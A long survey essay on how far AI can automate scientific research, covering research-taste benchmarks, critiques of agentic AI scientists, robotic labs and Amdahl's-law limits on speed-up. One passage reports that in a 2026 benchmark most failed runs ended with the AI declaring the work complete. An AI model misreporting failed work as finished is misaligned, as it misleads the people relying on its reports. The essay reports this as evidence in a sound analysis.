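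Anthropic's own test uses 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude. In each, a researcher working on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, went in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

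Anthropic acknowledges that this does not make Claude a better judge than the researchers, because it picked moments when the researcher's choice could be improved. Even a weaker judge could often improve on choices selected this way. A fairer test would include moments when the researcher chose well, or would put the same question to a second researcher. If the second researcher also beat the original choice 64% of the time, Claude would only have matched that researcher. The improvement from one model to the next is stronger evidence, because all the models were tested on the same moments, although a Claude model acting as judge may favour answers that resemble its own.

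Choosing what to try next in a debugging session is also a much smaller decision than judging whether a project is worth months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on the larger decision. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and included only scores in which the researchers had strong confidence. A model had to identify which proposal in each pair the researchers had preferred.

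The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was probably worse than other researchers and may have been little better than chance. It agreed 69% of the time on pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions.

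Being strong at other work did not seem to help. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents, but both scored near chance. Ninety-two pairs are too few to rank the models, but if judgement improved along with other abilities, these two should have shown some sign of it. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. They found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

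A defender of the models could object that TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. The experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Nobody carried out the projects to see which were worthwhile, so a model with better judgement than the experts might also get a low score.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence against this defence. It gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the area published in 2026. The agents fell well short. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper. Some of these should have been among the best if the agents had been seeing opportunities that people had missed.

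A more surprising result of the same study is that the agents were fairly good at finding the directions researchers went on to pursue, but worse at turning a direction into a concrete approach. This is the reverse of the usual account, in which people provide the direction and AI works out the method. A likely explanation is that the agents only wrote proposals. They couldn't try an approach, see it fail and choose another, which is how both people and agents usually find a method that works.

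*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) evaluated models' research decisions by their results instead of by opinions. On eight problems in AI research, either a model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent ran the experiments in both cases, so programming skill made no difference. The model and the expert each had 40 hours on one specialised chip. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model took 20, the model got a multiplier of 2.

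Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) when compared with the best expert on each problem, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months, so much of the recent progress has been in reaching a good result sooner.

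This is the best evidence so far that AI has some of the judgement that Clark's argument depends on. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for the AI, picking ones with quick feedback and a numerical score, and they say that their test covers only the experimental part of research taste.

Judgement also includes recognising a bad result, and AI's record on this is mixed. The swarm agents found serious errors in their own work. But in a 2026 benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, described by Gusev and Bernal Neira, three-quarters of the failed runs in one setup ended with a message that the work was complete. Those models have since been replaced, but Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about one of the newest. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

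AI's ability to choose problems might plausibly lag behind its other research skills, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A speed test provides one in minutes and an experiment on a small model in hours, but it may take years to learn whether a research problem was worth choosing. Developers could train models on old problems, whose importance is now known. That might work, but it would teach the models which problems people came to value in the past, and the problem that leads to the next advance as important as the transformer may not resemble any of them.

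## The view that current AI is unsuited to laboratory science

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that today's AI systems can help natural scientists but cannot replace them, and that larger models and better surrounding software will not be enough to change this. They accept that AI may work autonomously in mathematics, where checking is fast, and they give much weight to how much slower and less certain checking is in the laboratory. A proof checker can find a mistake in seconds, and a small training run produces a score within hours, but a chemist may take months to make a new material and still be unsure what the measurements mean.

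They would like somebody to build an AI scientist and don't think it impossible, but they object to the present design, in which developers train a language model on published text, adjust it to suit human raters, and connect it to tools for searching, coding and criticising drafts. They criticise it on four grounds, using the search for a better battery as an example.

A battery's electrolyte is the material that carries ions between the two electrodes. It is usually a liquid, and many chemists are looking for a solid to replace it. The solid must let lithium ions through easily, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture. Scientists don't fully understand how ions move through such solids, and no easily computed quantity covers everything a good electrolyte needs.

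### Choosing problems because they are easy to measure

One objection is that AI biases the choice of research problems towards those with numerical answers. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, after the American defence secretary of the Vietnam War. People who commit it measure whatever is easy to measure and treat the rest as unimportant. A program called MatterGen, for example, generates candidate materials with whatever property its user specifies. The user can ask for high conductivity, but somebody has to judge whether poor conductivity is what limits solid batteries. The problem might instead be instability at the electrodes or the difficulty of manufacture.

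The main evidence comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They took 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025 and trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which ones used AI. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75%. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

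To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues had another model turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew samples of AI papers and of other papers and measured how far each sample extended. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, which covered a narrower range of topics in more than 70% of some two hundred subfields.

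Bisht and colleagues take this to mean that AI has shrunk the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%, and Hao and colleagues say the same in their summary. But the figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't. Since fewer than 1% of the papers used AI, it can't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Most of the AI studied was older machine learning, and the analysis of language models is only preliminary. Above all, people chose the topics, so the study is about how scientists behave when they have AI tools.

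Hao and colleagues' finding about the cause is more useful. Whether researchers applied AI to a topic had almost nothing to do with its importance to funders, but apparently a lot to do with how much data was available. Anyone whose tools need data has a reason to work where data already exist. That reason would be weaker for a machine that could run its own experiments, because it could collect the data it lacked.

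An AI system would still need some way to tell an important question from a convenient one. Bisht and colleagues suggest training models on public reviews of papers and research proposals. Reviews of proposals are especially useful because reviewers write them before anyone knows how the research will turn out. But a model trained this way would learn what reviewers like, which may not be what is important. Even the experts in the TASTE test often disagreed at first about which proposals were better. The criticism is fair for current methods, and training on reviews may not solve the problem, but nothing in the criticism suggests that AI must always favor what it can measure.

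### What the literature leaves out

Journals publish conclusions more readily than the steps that led to them, and successes more readily than failures. A model that learns from journals therefore misses much of what experienced researchers know, including the skill that Polanyi thought nobody could put into words. In the electrolyte case, a chemist may know that a published recipe tends to produce an unwanted second compound, or that a high conductivity reading came from the shape of the sample. Several laboratories may have tried the same family of materials and dropped it without publishing anything.

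Failed experiments are worth learning from. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failures did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenites, a family of crystals. They use it to show how much is missing from the literature, but it also shows that a machine can learn from failures if it is given the records.

Automated laboratories can produce such records cheaply, as the robot Adam did when it logged every measurement behind its conclusions. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, reports that an AI model has begun writing entries in the laboratory notebook at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Bisht and colleagues go further and want every AI system to register its hypotheses in a public database before testing them. A program can do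 this automatically, and the database would preserve failures as well as successes. They also want laboratories to film procedures and have experienced researchers annotate the videos, though they admit this would be expensive.

Machines might learn some practical skills through practice instead. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues describe agents that develop new skills for laboratory robots, first in simulation and then on the real equipment. In one case, a robot arm used force and twist sensors to insert a part that its camera could not position precisely enough. The agents then ran an experiment with 96 small wells and 19 robotic stages on quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans. Fitting a part by feel is a modest skill, but it is the kind that students pick up at the bench and nobody writes down, so machines can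 learn at least some of what the literature leaves out.

Bisht and colleagues also raise a problem that more records would not fix. A model trained on the literature learns what most scientists believe and may dismiss any result that contradicts it. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which was impossible for a crystal under accepted theory. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded it. They may be right, but many of Shechtman's colleagues were hostile to the finding for years, and he did not receive a Nobel Prize for it until 2011. One scientist who refused to drop the finding was enough, and one AI system could be too, provided the systems differ from one another.

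### Whether the models all have the same ideas

Bisht and colleagues doubt that asking several language models produces a wide range of ideas, and they blame a common stage of training. After a model has learned from text, developers usually adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer. Earlier research found that this reduces the variety of a model's answers. Bisht and colleagues fear that a chemist who asked several models for new electrolytes would get variations on the same two well-known families of materials.

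They tested the general idea with 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology, and proposed ten new hypotheses to extend each paper, starting afresh for each hypothesis. The researchers had another model convert every hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means two hypotheses have the same meaning by this measure. They also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained, from one, if all ten were identical, to ten, if they had nothing in common.

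| Hypotheses compared | Similarity, materials | Similarity, biology | Distinct ideas in ten, materials | Distinct ideas in ten, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Different models, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The middle row shows similarities between models from different companies. Asking ten models instead of asking one model ten times added less than one distinct idea.

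This striking result doesn't show that human ratings cause the models to agree. The researchers did not test models from before that stage of training, so the models may agree because they learned from much the same text. They also didn't ask human scientists to do the task, and ten chemists who read the same paper might also have had only three or four ideas between them.

The instructions probably contributed too, because they required each model to base its hypothesis on a gap or open question identified in the paper, and most papers identify only a few. No model had access to earlier proposals, its own or the others', whereas a researcher who wanted variety would ask for ten different ideas. At least half of the models also ran at a low reasoning setting.

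Bisht and colleagues mention another comparison with people, in which leading models took a test that asks for words as unrelated in meaning as possible and scored below the average of the top half of human participants. Most people would also score below that average, so a model could do so and still be more inventive than the typical participant.

Bisht and colleagues have a better reply to the point about human scientists. They say that individual scientists are biased too, but a scientist who is wrong has to face critics who think differently. A second AI system will not provide the same correction if it shares the first one's blind spots. This would matter a great deal if a few models came to do most of the world's research. Developers could change this, and they point to training methods that try to preserve the whole range of raters' opinions instead of the most popular one.

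### Predictions and what happens when they fail

The last charge is that scientific benchmarks mostly reward a single correct prediction and involve no physical experiment. Bisht and colleagues describe how a good chemist responds when an electrolyte conducts less well than a simulation predicted. The chemist considers whether the simulation ignored the boundaries between the material's grains, or whether a second compound formed during heating. Either explanation could lead to a better simulation. A system that scores materials by how well they match its predictions might just discard this one.

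AI has also produced far more predictions than laboratories have tested. GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time its paper appeared. Nobody had tried to make most of the rest, so these figures don't give a success rate. But two materials scientists who assessed the proposed structures found that the overwhelming majority were not new, could not be made with current technology, or were not useful.

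Bisht and colleagues take their evidence about how agents treat results from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). Two researchers worked on both papers, so this is not independent support. Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas. Some tasks required the agent to follow a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required it to work something out, such as which ions a simulated solution contained, with only a limited amount of it to test.

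The agents did well on the procedures and worse on the investigations. In 68% of runs, an agent obtained evidence and then did not use it. Agents revised their beliefs in response to a refutation in only 26% of runs, and in 7% they used several independent tests to check one hypothesis. A Claude model did the labelling, so the exact figures depend on its judgement. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that people also fail to look for evidence against their ideas unless trained to.

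Ríos-García and colleagues also asked why some runs succeeded and others failed. They compared three language models, each running in two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Of the variation in success that they could explain, 41.4% came from the model's reasoning ability, 30.1% from the task and its scope, and only 1.5% from the scaffold. They conclude that better scaffolds cannot fix the problem.

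That goes further than the experiment allows, because the shares depend on what the researchers chose to compare. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the two scaffolds were similarly simple, so the models were bound to account for most of the variation. The result also seems to conflict with Bisht and colleagues' claim that larger models won't help, because if reasoning ability matters most, models with more of it should do better. Ríos-García and colleagues answer that the stronger models in their tests succeeded more often but handled evidence in much the same way. All three models are now old, and it is an open question whether the pattern holds for the models of late 2026.

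### Eve with a language model

A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden revised a hypothesis after a physical experiment contradicted it. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which connects the robot Eve, originally built to search for drugs, to a language model and to programs that reason with logic. The university announced the work in September 2026.

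A logic program and a statistical program, not the language model, produced the 1,933 hypotheses. The logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, and the statistical program linked these patterns to the levels of amino acids inside the cells. One pattern was that strains with little resistance to lithium tend to contain less of the amino acid arginine. If the shortage causes the low resistance, feeding arginine to yeast should help it survive lithium.

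GPT-4o then wrote several experimental plans for each hypothesis, and a second agent chose the best. A third agent turned that plan into instructions for the machines, and software checked those instructions against the original hypothesis. Robots prepared the yeast and grew it for 20 hours, with up to ten repeats of each condition, and a mass spectrometer measured the chemicals inside the cells. Each experiment included a control, usually a different amino acid, to show whether any effect was specific to the substance in the hypothesis.

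| Substance added | Source of stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Specific to the substance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
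| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | Unclear | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | Unclear | No |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | Unclear | No |

Three of the nine predictions were right, three were the wrong way round, and three experiments were inconclusive. The strongest result was for caffeine and arginine, the only case in which every part of the hypothesis held up. On its own, caffeine reduced growth by 53%, and arginine reduced it by 2.5% for each unit of concentration. When the yeast received both, each unit of arginine cut growth by a further 19%. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, as predicted, but the level of glutamate inside the cells did not clearly rise, so the proposed explanation may be wrong.

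The aminoadipate result came from the system's second attempt at a problem. It had predicted that glutamate would make formic acid more harmful to yeast, but glutamate made it less harmful. A statistical program then searched the chemical measurements from that experiment for substances associated with resistance to formic acid. Aminoadipate ranked highest among those the laboratory had in stock. The system tested it and found that it partly protected the yeast, which nobody had shown before. Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that aminoadipate and formic acid are each very toxic to yeast on their own, so the apparent protection may partly reflect a limit on how much more harm the second poison could do.

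Bisht and colleagues say that current agentic systems have no mechanism for feeding physical results back into the models that made the predictions. The system described here has one, at least for simple hypotheses. It also keeps a record of its failed experiments. The last row of the table needed no new experiment, because the system found in its database that it had already tested proline with formic acid as a control for something else.

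The system supports part of their case, though. Its language model was the same version of GPT-4o that Ríos-García and colleagues had tested, but other programs proposed the hypotheses and judged the results, and a database recorded them all. Bisht and colleagues recommend something similar, a permanent record of a system's beliefs that the system updates after every experiment. They expect such systems to need both logical and learned methods. The yeast work suggests that a weak model can contribute to discoveries if the software around it is good enough, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% figure.

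People prepared the chemical stocks and reference samples, sometimes carried plates between machines, and moved files between computers that had no network connection. They also checked every experimental plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues think that better robots and software could take over these jobs, and say that the system needed no intellectual input beyond defining its scope. But in defining the scope, people decided that the system would study yeast, what form its hypotheses would take and what would count as a result. When the researchers tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language model tended to confuse the direction of the effects.

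Ross King, who led the work, told Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, that people remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. In his survey, King also lists practical experimental understanding and recognizing important questions among the things people still do better. Although he is among the most optimistic people in the field, he agrees with Bisht and colleagues on these two points about what AI can do at present.

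### What breaks, and who repairs it

Self-driving laboratories have problems that no benchmark for language models would reveal. For *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, Sisson (2026) visited the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests inorganic materials overnight with nobody present. It runs experiments about a hundred times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, everything stops, and the robots can't always restart themselves. The laboratory then messages a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

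According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), such laboratories fail more often because of physical problems than because the software chose a slightly worse experiment. Nozzles clog, mixtures set too early, instruments drift and chemicals age. The software also proposes mixtures that the equipment can't make.

A breakdown can also mislead the software. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) distinguishes a real negative result from invalid evidence and from a mechanical failure, and warns against giving all three the same low score. If a blocked nozzle delivers half the intended dose and the software records only a poor yield, it will learn to avoid a recipe that might have worked. The same survey describes people regrinding samples from an automated platform and heating them to a higher temperature, which produced two more of the platform's target materials. The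 platform's robots could already grind and heat, but they may not have been able to add an extra round of grinding to the sequence by themselves.

Engineers are automating the simplest repairs. The software in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) restarts an experiment after most faults, unless the fault is certain to recur, as with an impossible recipe. It calls a person if the same fault happens twice in a row. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues instead let a human operator clear faults by remote control. To train software to do more of this work, engineers need many examples of failures, but few exist, so *LabRobFail* (2026) provides simulated ones. Robots can't safely learn by trial and error on real chemical procedures, because many steps are irreversible.

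Errors can come from interpretation as well as equipment. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that its robots had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. Human laboratories make such mistakes too, but a much faster laboratory can make more of them in the same time unless checking speeds up as well.

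### Slow and unreliable answers from nature

Better training could address much of Bisht and colleagues' criticism of narrow ideas and missing records, but it can't make experiments as fast as a proof checker. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in biology and medicine in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics, a system can generate huge numbers of candidate answers and check each one at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives researchers noisy, incomplete information.

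Noisy laboratory tests can produce more false discoveries than true ones. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true and a test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If a machine tests 100 hypotheses, 8 of the 10 true ones will pass, but so will 18 of the 90 false ones. More than two-thirds of its apparent discoveries will be wrong. Retesting the 26 that passed would leave about six true hypotheses and four false ones, if the errors are independent. A system for mathematics can propose a million proofs and accept any that pass the checker, but a system for biology that worked this way would accept mostly false results. It has to propose better hypotheses or pay for many more tests.

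This affects some sciences outside mathematics less than others. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Stanford that ran psychology experiments on real people. The agents chose the questions that would best separate competing theories, put them to paid volunteers online, analysed the answers and wrote new theories. In one study, 359 people judged which of two series of coin tosses looked more random. In all three areas they worked on, the agents found theories that predicted people's answers better than the leading published ones. Humans had chosen the areas and supplied the starting theories, and the winning theory about coin tosses was much more complicated than its rivals. But the agents were studying part of the natural world, human behaviour, and they could do so because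 a program can recruit volunteers and get their answers quickly.

The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) finds the same pattern across fields. Systems work more independently when a computer can run and check the research than when it depends on physical work, delayed results or mixed kinds of evidence. Bisht and colleagues propose to narrow the gap by training models on simulators, which can replace an experiment and return results immediately. This should help wherever the simulator is accurate. But scientists don't yet understand how ions move through solid electrolytes, so a model trained on a simulator of them can learn only the current, incomplete theory.

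Slow and noisy experiments would hold back any machine scientist, however it was trained. They hold back human scientists too, so they are no reason to think that people will always be needed. But they do expose a weakness in current AI training methods. Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scored attempts, which is practical when each attempt is a proof or a short program. A graduate student becomes a competent experimentalist after a few years in the laboratory, with far fewer attempts and often no clear score for any of them. Learning from so little feedback is therefore possible, but these methods are poor at it.

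## Why automating most of science may change less than automating all of it

If AI took over most of science, leaving only the slow experiments and a few decisions that people kept for themselves, those remaining parts could still determine how fast research advanced. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, faced this problem in 2021 while arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history.

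Karnofsky's argument depends on what he calls a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. This means one or more AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Progress currently depends on a supply of human minds that grows slowly. Machines that did the same work could copy themselves, and the copies could look for cheaper ways to make more. Karnofsky thinks the result could be an explosion of discoveries.

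### The missing 1%

Karnofsky says in *Weak point in “most important century”* that the weakest part of his argument is its reliance on full automation. AI might do only 99% of what progress requires. It might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory clearance. People might not trust it with jobs it could do well. The remaining 1% could hold up everything else. Even AI that did all the work might have to wait for experiments to finish. He accepts most of this, and admits that he hasn't shown how every activity could become fast enough.

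He replies that fully automating a few activities might be enough. If AI could keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, each would help produce more of the others. Energy, materials and computing power could then grow explosively, even if much of the economy still needed people.

This helps only to a degree, because those activities have slow steps too. A new chip design has to go through a factory, and a new mine usually needs a permit. Even a huge supply of computing power wouldn't shorten a five-year clinical trial. Still, engineers can test a solar panel much faster than doctors can test a drug for old age, so Karnofsky's loop might avoid the slowest parts of science.

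### A speed limit

Simple arithmetic shows how much the remainder matters. Let a project take one unit of time, and let *f* be the share of that time that machines take over. If they work *s* times as fast as people, their share now takes *f*/*s*. The rest still takes 1 − *f*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it can use many processors at once.

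| Share of time automated | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 1,000 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

If machines work 1,000 times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work raises the overall speed-up from 91 times to 1,000. If they work only ten times as fast, the speed-up rises from 9.2 times to 10, which hardly matters. Karnofsky's 99% objection therefore becomes more serious as AI gets faster.

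The formula uses shares of time, not shares of tasks, and a single task can take up much of a project. Suppose a 24-month project includes six months of unavoidable waiting, perhaps for mice to age or a regulator to decide. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take six months, so AI could at most make it four times faster. Cutting the other 18 months to 18 days would already make the project about 3.6 times faster, leaving little for better AI to add.

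### Ways around the limit

The formula gives the time one project takes, not the number of projects a field completes. If AI does the desk work, a group that used to run one project can run twenty at the same time. Each still takes at least six months, but the group gets twenty results. This suits drug screening, where the tests are independent. It doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and it requires twenty times as many mice, instruments or volunteers.

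AI can also reduce the waiting by choosing experiments better. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, AI can compare earlier results with hypotheses on a scale no individual could match, which should improve the design of the next experiment. Suppose the six months of waiting consist of three two-month experiments. If better design makes two of them unnecessary, the maximum speed-up rises from 4 times to 12 times. Replacing an experiment with a simulation removes the wait, but requires understanding the system well enough to simulate it.

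The formula is also too optimistic in one respect, because it ignores new work that automation creates. Suppose machines take over 90% of a project and do that part 1,000 times as fast, but people then spend a tenth of the original project time checking the results. The whole project then goes about 5 times as fast, instead of about 10.

### Ideas waiting for tests

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. Saving that much of a 40-hour week would allow about a fifth more work if every stage of research could expand equally.

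The scientists' answers suggest that the later stages of research can't keep up with the earlier ones. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, over the past two years. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Checking AI output also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

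These are scientists' own impressions, and Hall notes that online panels may have attracted frequent users of AI. A longer list of hypotheses can be useful, since a scientist with more ideas can test the best ones, but someone has to pick them out. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats this selection as the main problem once reasoning becomes abundant, and notes that human experts decided which ideas from Google's Co-Scientist received laboratory time.

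A randomised trial provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to its coding agent, Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more projects but did not submit or post more papers.

We would expect that if later steps were holding up the work, but there are other possible explanations. Six months is a short time to finish a social science study. The two groups also didn't work very differently, since 42% of those offered the agent used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own did produce more than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive anyway.

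In *Science at the Frontier*, a study of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The most common reason they gave was that AI completes research tasks faster. But more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT were for reading and writing, and how much faster reading and writing can speed up discovery is limited by the other steps in research.

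### More papers without more progress

Even if AI leads to more papers, science may not advance any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while every available measure shows that progress stayed constant or slowed. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, the scientists rated early and later ones about equally. Matt Clancy found that about 90% of the discoveries that won prizes in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with only 50% in 2015.

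None of these measures is very good. Prizes may come later because committees take longer to recognise important work. Another measure uses citations to identify papers that disrupt their field, but by that measure the AlphaFold paper isn't disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the evidence for a fall in progress per paper, researcher and dollar is much clearer than the evidence for a fall in overall progress.

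Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the sheer number of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so when too many appear, they stick to the well-known ones and miss unusual ideas. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which favours safe projects. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that researchers who use AI publish more papers than others but on a narrower range of topics.

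This explanation can't cover everything. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite economists who found that it takes more and more researchers to keep computer chips improving at the same rate. Much of that research happens in companies, where careers depend less on publishing. The more familiar explanation, that the easier discoveries have already been made, fits chips better. But Narayanan and Kapoor think it can at most explain slowdowns within a field, because new tools keep opening new fields.

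One reader objected that the essay is about AI like 2025's, while the company leaders it criticises were predicting what much more capable systems would do. The toll-booth argument does seem strongest for partial automation, where AI writes papers and people still have to read them. If AI could also read the papers and judge them well, human attention would no longer be the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor would still object that people need to understand the results. They describe how the mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians began to leave the field. His papers were hard to follow, and less credit was left to win. Thurston believed plenty of interesting questions remained, so even a burst of correct results can slow a field down.

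### How weak the weak links are

In economics, a weak link is a step that holds back a whole process. Jones (2026) gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers can invert a matrix, a standard calculation, very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He thinks large gains in economic growth will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

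How much a weak link matters depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Amdahl's law assumes that it is zero, so that a project always needs the same amount of each kind of work. If it is 0.5, extra analysis can partly make up for scarce experiments, and the formula becomes

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/√*s*)².

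With 90% automation and machines 1,000 times as fast, the speed-up is then about 61 instead of 10.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models of AI and growth usually set the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67. But those figures are based on estimates of how machines replace labour across the whole economy, which are poor evidence of whether a chemist can replace an experiment with more analysis. And when a project is waiting for a regulator's decision, more analysis cannot replace that decision.

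The effect differs greatly between fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines data from 207,000 research sessions with a model of how much more research the same budget could pay for in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Computer science | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Every scientist uses today's AI | 1.96 times | 1.41 times (chemistry) |
| AI does 75% of the non-physical work | About 8 times | 2 to 3 times |
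| AI does all the non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

A Chinese news report, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), explains why the gains stop at about 16-fold. In the model, an hour of a scientist's work costs $95, and AI can do the same work for $6. The price of AI therefore sets the limit, which would double in fields without physical work if that price halved.

Researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work, which the model leaves to people. Amdahl's law would then limit the gain to 2.3, while an elasticity of 0.5 would allow 3.3, so other work in the model can presumably make up for some of the missing experiments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that the model doesn't fully account for equipment, materials or the quality of the hypotheses. Better laboratory robots would raise the limit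 by reducing the time people spend on physical work.

AI research involves little physical work, but its experiments need computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Their estimates range from easy substitution to none. They conclude that such a shortage could hold back progress even after AI has taken over the thinking, if progress depends on experiments with the largest models.

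People who accept that weak links matter can still disagree about how fast they will disappear. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate that machines' productivity at a given task has historically grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Once a task is automated, it therefore keeps speeding up as the machines improve. In their fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones does and, mainly for that reason, predicts growth of at least 30%.

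### Whether the last steps become worth automating

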